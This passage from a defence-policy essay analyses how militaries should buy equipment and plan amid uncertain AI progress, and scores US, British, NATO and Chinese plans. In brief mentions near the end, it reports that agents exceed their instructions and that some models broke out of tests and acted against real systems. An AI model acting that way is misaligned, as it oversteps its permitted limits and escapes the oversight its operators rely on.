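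These are mostly plans, and progress on the supporting policy has been slow. GAO made 14 recommendations on modular design in January 2025, and a year later the Pentagon had yet to act on 11 of them. Two programmes, including the cruise missile programme, told GAO that their greatest difficulty was standards changing after they had begun to verify their designs. Another said that contractors were reluctant to adopt new standards.

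Modular design still requires a forecast of which parts will change and what their replacements will need. A standard connection is of little use if a new AI processor gives off more heat than the ship can remove, or if its radio interferes with the ship's radar. A standard with generous margins will last longer, but every ship then has to carry the spare capacity.

### Buy some equipment for shorter lives

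Danzig's ninth proposition borrows Stewart Brand's distinction, in *How Buildings Learn*, between "high road" buildings, which are elegant and built to last but hard to alter, and "low road" buildings, which are cheap, temporary and easy to change. Danzig thinks the Pentagon has come to favour the high-road approach too much. He wants it to build more equipment designed for short lives, particularly uncrewed vehicles, which it could replace about as often as computers.

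The usual objection to buying short-lived equipment is that durable equipment costs less per year, but that depends on the durable equipment staying useful. Suppose a long-lived vessel costs $100 million and lasts 30 years, while a simpler one costs $40 million and lasts ten. Three simple vessels in succession cost $120 million, which is $20 million more than the long-lived one. But if the long-lived vessel becomes obsolete after ten years, the navy also has to buy two simple vessels, which brings the total to $180 million. If the chance of this is p, the long-lived vessel costs $(100 + 80p) million on average, so the simple ones are cheaper if p is more than 25%.

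This rule suits small uncrewed boats better than aircraft carriers, since a carrier takes more than ten years to build and would then serve for only ten. Short service lives also make a navy dependent on future budgets. If a later government refuses to pay for replacements, a navy whose boats have worn out will have none left, whereas it could have kept using longer-lived ships for a while.

### Keep competing designs

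In his tenth proposition, Danzig recommends starting more defence programmes than the budget can sustain, comparing them and closing the weakest. Markets similarly don't require anyone to know in advance which company is right. One company invests on the assumption that something will happen, another that it won't, and money moves to whichever was correct.

The armed services already provide some of this variety. When the Pentagon finally bought better-protected vehicles, the Army chose one weighing 40,000 pounds for Iraq. The Marines wanted one closer to a Humvee's 16,000 pounds, because that was what their helicopters could carry. Commanders in Afghanistan, who valued mobility more than commanders in Iraq did, therefore had more to choose from. Allies can also add variety. The United States had spent too little on its own minesweepers, and Italy's investment in them protected it when it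 wanted some for the Strait of Hormuz.

Drone Dominance is a recent example of a purchase built around competition. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan for 12 companies to make 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first of four rounds, and for five companies to make 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. DroneXL (2026) reports that 25 companies competed in the first round and 11 won orders. About 100 troops flew the drones in simulated combat after two hours' training on each type, and their scores decided which companies won. The second round was to add jamming of radio and GPS signals. The War Department, the Pentagon's new name for itself, says six-month sprints are replacing cycles of several years.

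The Army gave the programme's total as about 340,000 drones over two years, but West (2026) told the Senate that the aim was more than 200,000 by January 2028.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts Ukraine's hundreds of competing firms and volunteer groups with Russia's centralised approach. Both countries have introduced new systems at unprecedented speed during their war, so the comparison does not clearly show that competition is faster. Ukraine's system does give it more designs to fall back on if one stops working.

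Competition means paying for some designs that the ministry later drops. Critics will call this waste, and officials have to admit publicly that some projects failed. Troops also have to learn and maintain several types of equipment. A ministry can easily afford 11 types of $5,000 drone. It could perhaps afford to have competing battleships designed on paper, but not to build two rival classes.

### A purchase in stages

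The simplest way to combine these rules is to buy a small first batch, watch what happens and then decide about the rest. The example below compares this with buying the whole fleet at once. The figures are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

A fleet bought now costs 100. It is worth 160 if AI progresses slowly, because the ships stay useful for decades, but only 40 if AI progresses fast. The ministry could instead buy a first batch for 30. If AI progresses slowly, the ministry buys the rest for 85, and the whole fleet is worth 150 rather than 160 because some ships arrive later. If AI progresses fast, the ministry buys no more ships, and the first batch is worth 15.

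| Choice | Net value if AI is slow | Net value if AI is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the whole fleet now | 160 − 100 = 60 | 40 − 100 = −60 |
| Buy in stages | 150 − 30 − 85 = 35 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the probability of fast progress. The average net values are:

- whole fleet now: 60(1 − q) − 60q = 60 − 120q
- in stages: 35(1 − q) − 15q = 35 − 50q

Buying the whole fleet is best when q is below 25/70, or about 36%, because 60 − 120q is then more than 35 − 50q. Buying in stages is best from there up to 70%, where 35 − 50q reaches zero. Above 70%, the ministry should not start. An official who puts q at 40% and another who puts it at 65% would therefore both order the first batch. Buying in stages also has the smallest maximum regret, 25 compared with 60 for either of the other choices.

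By staging the purchase, the ministry gives up 25 if AI progress is slow and saves 45 if it is fast. The saving depends on noticing fast progress in time, so the ministry needs signposts that would lead it to stop the purchase. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it misses fast progress and buys the rest of a fleet worth only 40. It then loses 75 instead of 15, so its average loss when progress is fast rises to 30. Staging is now worth 35 − 65q, and it is the best choice only if q is between about 45% and 54%.

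The price of the second batch also matters. If skilled workers left during the pause and the rest of the fleet cost 100 instead of 85, staging would be best only between about 47% and 57%. Stopping can be expensive too. When the Navy cut its frigate programme, officials planned to spend $2 billion on other work for the shipyard and on training and keeping its workforce.

The example also assumes that buying nothing does no harm. If the country needed the ships and going without them did harm worth 20, buying the first batch would be better than buying nothing even if fast progress were certain, because the loss from the batch would be only 15.

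Buying in stages works best for equipment that arrives quickly. The Pentagon planned to spend $150 million of its $1 billion Drone Dominance programme in the first round, and the winners had five months to deliver, so it could learn from those drones before spending most of the money. A navy whose first ship takes 12 years would have to order the second batch before it had learned much from the first ship. It could still stage the purchase by paying first for a design and a prototype of the riskiest parts.

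### The argument over hedging

Buying in stages is a hedge, and people disagree about how much a government should spend on hedges. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government is not ready, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards, and better-prepared rivals could move ahead. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that prepared will only have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring, which would have been useful anyway.

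Critics reply that money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. The harm from preparing too much is spread out and delayed, so people tend to underestimate it. The argument can also justify almost any precaution. If a 1% chance of losing $10 billion justifies spending $100 million, then 20 such dangers justify spending $2 billion, and a ministry with only $1 billion to spare still has to choose among them.

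The case for preparing early is convincing for testing and expertise, which are cheap compared with a fleet, but weaker for weapons. A navy that retires working ships to pay for uncrewed ones takes a risk now to reduce a later one, and either risk could lead to disaster.

Hedging can also spread money too thinly. Under Lanchester's square law, 300 drones have a strength proportional to 300², or 90,000. If an enemy can fight them as two separate groups of 150, their combined strength falls to 45,000. Two half-sized forces that cannot support each other may therefore be worth much less than one force of the same total size.

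Lyons and colleagues see a similar problem in the funding of new technology. Promising projects receive small research contracts and then disappear, because the money for purchases has gone to established weapons. Private investors stay away without steady demand. Lyons and colleagues propose that each armed service spend at least 20% of its procurement budget on evolving technologies. They point out that government purchases of aircraft for the postal service in the 1920s, and of semiconductors in the 1950s, helped build those industries.

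Those successes were chosen with hindsight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including an augmented-reality headset for the Army, have wasted billions since 1990, often without producing anything troops could use. Large early commitments can fail as well as small ones. The 20% rule is itself a hedge, since it leaves up to 80% of the money for established weapons, and Lyons and colleagues say the United States cannot abandon its current arsenal.

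Another objection to waiting is that it lets rivals get ahead. Lyons and colleagues describe this decade as a closing window and illustrate the danger with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2027, which the United States loses. The scenario doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Sarma and colleagues argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, that pausing research whenever forecasts change helps more consistent competitors. This is a good reason to keep research going, but not to order a whole fleet before it has produced results.

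Some hedges would also take too long. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI before 2030. If they are right, a ship that takes 12 years to arrive would come too late, and so would even many of the preparations Sarma and colleagues recommend. A ministry that takes the early dates seriously should favour steps it can finish within months, such as training staff, repairing software and adding testers.

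### Purchases both sides can accept

People who favour early commitment and people who favour hedging should be able to agree on several purchases:

- **Experts, testing and monitoring.** Sarma and colleagues consider these worthwhile whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. A force that wants to adopt AI quickly needs them even more, because it will have more models to test.
- **Networks, data and room for upgrades.** Secure networks, usable records, spare electrical power and standard connections can support whichever models turn out to be best.
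- **Munitions and flexible factories.** Stocks are needed for the first weeks of a war and factories for the months after, whatever happens to AI.
- **Small competitions for cheap equipment.** These give supporters of new technology real orders, and give sceptics test results before the large orders.

Agreeing on the list does not settle how much to spend on each item. A ministry could start with whatever would take longest to build in a crisis, such as a trained group of testers or a supply of motors that does not depend on a rival.

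The value of large platforms is still disputed, but some purchases can't be delayed until the dispute is settled. Old missile submarines wear out whether or not AI makes their replacements easier to find, and the first Columbia-class boat is already at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. A government that wants to keep such a force has to order the hulls now. It can choose the sensors, software and decoys later, and pay for enough spare space and power on board to change them again.

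## Judging how governments plan for AI

A ministry can publish an impressive AI strategy that has little effect on what it buys, or plan carefully and publish almost nothing. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by asking five questions about any defence plan:

1. Does it state its assumptions about AI?
2. Does it consider more than one pace of AI progress?
3. Does it name signposts, and the people who watch them?
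4. Does it keep money and authority free to change course?
5. Does it set a date for review?

The answers need strict marking. "AI will transform warfare" hardly counts as an assumption, because nothing in the next few years could show it is false. A review has to allow for the possibility that the plan was wrong, so a deadline for delivering a system doesn't count as a review date. If there is good reason to think a secret document contains the answer, the fair mark is "unknown" rather than "missing".

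The test assesses only whether a ministry would notice that it was wrong about AI and be able to respond, so a plan could meet all five criteria and still lead the ministry to buy the wrong ships.

### The committee that Congress ordered

American law now requires the Pentagon to do some of this. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee on advanced AI. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other eleven named members are the deputy heads of the five armed services and the National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for buying weapons, research, intelligence and finance, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The secretary can add more members.

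The committee has to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI, and a strategy for adopting them, with measurable goals that the Pentagon can use in its budgets. It must analyse where AI is heading "across multiple time horizons", covering frontier models, agents, new kinds of chips and the infrastructure they need, and examine where rivals are heading. Finally, it must work out how advanced AI would affect operational commanders and how to defend against an enemy's use of it.

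The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary has to report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish everything except a classified annex. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

As written, this meets much of the test. A committee that studied several time horizons would find it hard to assume a single pace of progress, although the law doesn't forbid it. But Congress did not ask for signposts or set a date for revising the report. The committee has no money of its own to reallocate, though several of its members have a lot of influence over the budget.

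The law also leaves AGI undefined. The original Senate bill (Rounds, 2025) called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the act defined AGI as systems that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, committee members could be forecasting different things. The Pentagon may have added to the confusion in November by renaming its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, though *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the office's mission has not changed.

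There is no public evidence that the committee has met. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up, and no announcement seems to have followed. It may have met in private, since the law doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public about meetings. As of early December, the committee's report is due in eight weeks.

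Even if the committee started on time, it may have met only three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy senior members will pass the work to subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the difficult disagreements for later. They want Congress to keep asking questions, especially in the committee's last eleven months, after the report, when it has nothing specific to deliver.

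One senator has already done so. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reproduces his letter of 3 March to the defence secretary. In it, Banks deals with the question about pace better than the law does. "We do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly," he wrote, and he advised the Pentagon to prepare for a variety of possibilities. He also asked how well it could predict what Chinese models could do before their release, and which indicators, such as electricity use, cooling and the movement of chips, would reveal a secret Chinese data centre. Those indicators would make good signposts. Banks requested a briefing within 60 days, and it is unclear whether he got one.

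A letter does not bind the Pentagon. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding firmer duties to the 2027 defence bill. The Pentagon's AI chief would have to define tiers of AGI, hold war games about it and write response plans. A permanent team would be responsible for watching the signposts. It would track the progress of China and other rivals and report at least once a year. Another clause would require the findings to feed into the military's contingency plans within a year. The amendment is only a proposal, but it shows what section 1535 left out.

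### The Pentagon's AI strategy and the National Defense Strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is much more definite about the future. The Department of War (2026) predicted in the opening lines that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Kraus quotes a more useful sentence from the strategy, in which the department calls for treating moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't fully do what its owners intend.

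That sentence deserves credit, because few governments state a load-bearing assumption so openly. The rule that the Pentagon must adopt frontier models within 30 days of release depends on it. The assumption is probably true of a model that drafts supply requests but could easily be false of one that helps choose targets. A signpost might be the number of times a month that an agent exceeds its instructions, with a level at which the 30-day rule would be suspended. The strategy's best-known deadlines, such as the missed one in July for first demonstrations, show whether the Pentagon is carrying out the strategy, but they can't show whether the assumption behind it still holds.

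The strategy gives officials authority to change plans, but mainly to speed them up. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that a special team can waive any requirement that isn't in law and take other delays to the deputy secretary. Officials who want to slow a project have much less support, and the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February.

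Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI systems, but on a slow timetable. According to Basumallik and colleagues, section 1533 of the same act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A model that entered service in January 2026 could therefore be in use for two years before the first assessment was due. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it might never apply to a powerful model available to a small team. It also exempts systems used solely for research or testing.

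The 2026 National Defense Strategy, which the Pentagon released two weeks after the AI strategy, is supposed to define what the armed forces are for. Its priorities are defending the American homeland, deterring China, getting allies to do more and rebuilding the arms industry. It addresses the contingency that several opponents will act at once, but it mentions AI only in passing, as one of the technologies that should help the arms industry.

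The AI strategy is hard to reconcile with the National Defense Strategy, which sets priorities for the whole force. If AI will redefine military affairs within ten years, the defense strategy should explain what that means for ships, bases and nuclear weapons. If not, the haste of the AI strategy needs another justification. A classified version may deal with this. The AI Futures Steering Committee could also connect the two, but its named members do not include the under secretary for policy, whose office drafts the National Defense Strategy.

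### Britain's defence review and risk register

Britain's Defence AI Strategy shows how quickly such a document can become outdated. The Ministry of Defence published it in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It aimed to make the armed forces ready for AI and to adopt the technology quickly and on a large scale. Nobody could fairly blame the ministry for failing to predict ChatGPT, but an early review date would have given it a reason to reconsider the strategy within months.

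The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 is stronger on the freedom to change course. It recommended that the ministry spend at least 10% of its equipment budget on novel technologies each year. It also proposed signing contracts within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial products. These limits fit the case for ordering a hull early and choosing its software late. The government accepted all the review's recommendations but missed its own autumn 2025 deadline for the investment plan that was to show how it would pay for them.

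The review also backed a land force made up of about 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable uncrewed systems and 40% expendable weapons. That mix depends on uncrewed systems still working when an enemy jams their radio links. The public version includes no signpost for this assumption, so it is unclear what evidence would lead the Army to keep more crewed vehicles.

British officials have considered several possible rates of AI progress, but not in the defence review. The Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI falls short of expectations. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could monitor many of the signposts a defence planner needs. But Britain seems to lack a rule that connects the institute's results to what the Ministry of Defence buys.

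The National Risk Register treats AI differently. It is the public version of a classified assessment, and it scores each acute risk for impact and for likelihood. The likelihood score is the estimated chance of a reasonable worst case within two years for a deliberate attack, or within five years for an accident or natural hazard. Scores fall into five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.

Those horizons make sense for deciding what emergency services need now, because estimates for the next two years are more reliable than estimates for the next twenty. They work badly for a growing danger. Suppose the chance of a devastating cyber attack by AI agents is 0.1% this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one such attack is about 0.3% within two years, which falls in the second-lowest band, and about 72% within ten. A minister reading the register would see only the two-year figure,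 even though a navy needs the ten-year figure when it orders a frigate.

The government has partly avoided this problem by classing AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that can make other dangers worse. Chronic risks don't receive the same likelihood scores. This is reasonable, since any single number for AI would hide deep disagreement, but it removes the pressure that a high score puts on a department. The register could instead give a range of likelihoods for ten and twenty years ahead, or list the events that would lead officials to reassess the risk.

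### NATO and China

NATO does best on review dates. It repeats its planning cycle every four years, and its members agreed in 2025 to review their new spending plans in 2029. It also revised its AI strategy in July 2024, less than three years after adopting the first one. But if the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold over one four-year cycle. Each member's targets are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they allow for more than one pace of AI progress.

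China's public documents give a single schedule. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as approaching and set 2035 as the date for modernising the armed forces. These goals show what the leadership wants, not what it expects. China can change course in each five-year plan, but it has not said publicly how it would respond to faster or slower progress in AI.

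| Plan | Assumptions | More than one pace | Signposts and watchers | Freedom to change course | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 committee | Unknown until it reports | Partly | Missing | Partly | Partly: one report |
| Pentagon AI strategy | Met | Missing | Missing | Partly: mostly to go faster | Missing |
| US National Defense Strategy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: a new strategy every four years |
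| British defence review and risk register | Partly | Partly: in separate scenarios | Partly: no link to purchases | Partly | Partly: the register is revised |
| NATO planning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Met |
| Chinese AI plan and white paper | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: five-year plans |

These marks involve judgement, and a reader with access to secret documents might change many of them. None of the plans clearly earns a pass for signposts, even though signposts cost little compared with almost anything else a ministry buys.

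### What American officials expect

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in September 2026, gives some idea of what government insiders think. It collected answers from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

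Respondents expected AGI-like systems around 2032, and systems far beyond human ability about five years later. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% put the chance at 10% or more. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

Respondents were more worried about institutions than about technology. Asked what was most lacking in defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that respondents also cited a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" in written answers. The August scenario pilot also suggested that governments could not improvise much of what an AI emergency would require.

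The sample does not represent American officials in general. The team found people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, sent 350 invitations and offered each respondent $150. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't reply would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall from 87% of respondents to about 28% of those invited. Sixteen people answered in interviews, which may have made them less candid. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department, but the survey's 47% figure covers only those with government experience. People who had served in the department make up about 41% of the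 whole sample.

The wording adds to the uncertainty, because "outside human control" could mean one agent escaping for a day or a permanent loss of control. All the answers also came before AI companies began disclosing in late July that some of their models had broken out of tests and acted against real systems.

For a planner, the disagreement is more informative than the median. The middle half of the answers on loss of control ran from 15% to 75%, and responses clustered at both extremes, so few respondents may hold a view near 33%. A plan built on the average would suit hardly anyone. The disagreement is good evidence of deep uncertainty among the people who advise on these decisions, though the sample can't show how common each view is.

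### The case for existing practice

Officials could fairly object that outsiders are judging governments by the wrong documents. Governments keep their most detailed planning secret, and they have good reasons to hide some of the information the test requires. If a navy published the size of drone attack that would make it stop building large ships, its rival would know what to stage or conceal. Officials also write public strategies partly to persuade legislators, allies and companies, so they tend to leave out doubts that they discuss in private.

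This strongly supports keeping trigger values secret but does little to justify the other gaps. A government reveals little by announcing that a named official watches AI progress, or that it will review a plan in eighteen months. The survey also gives some reason for pessimism about what the secret documents contain, since many of its respondents have worked on such planning and have little confidence in their institutions. But some left government years ago and may not know about recent work.

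Another defence is that a slow organisation needs one clear direction. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Horowitz describes the Pentagon as one of many large organisations whose impressive AI trials fail to spread. A list of contingencies can make this worse, because anyone who opposes a change can point to a future in which it would be a mistake.

There is some evidence that firm orders work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told a House hearing in spring 2026 that he had inherited a "laundry list" of 14 critical technologies and cut it to six. According to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, he also said that the number of people using AI in the department had risen from 80,000 to 1.4 million in five months. Part of that rise is compliance with the order to use GenAI.mil, but a paper setting out four possible futures is unlikely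 to have produced the same increase.

Firm direction is therefore a reasonable way to get staff to try software, which is cheap and easy to replace. It is much riskier for a warship, because the Pentagon can't reverse the decision to buy one in a few months if the forecast behind it proves wrong. McNamara's single scenario also gave the Pentagon a clear direction, and the Army was still driving the resulting vehicles in Iraq.

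A ministry can issue troops a short, definite order while a small group of senior officials keeps the list of contingencies, watches the signposts and decides when the order should change. Section 1535's committee would give the Pentagon such a group if its members do the work themselves.

A ministry could pass the test just by adding a few paragraphs to its next strategy. Legislators can guard against this by asking for an example of a signpost that led the ministry to change its spending. If the ministry has none after several years of rapid AI progress, its signposts probably have little influence on its decisions.
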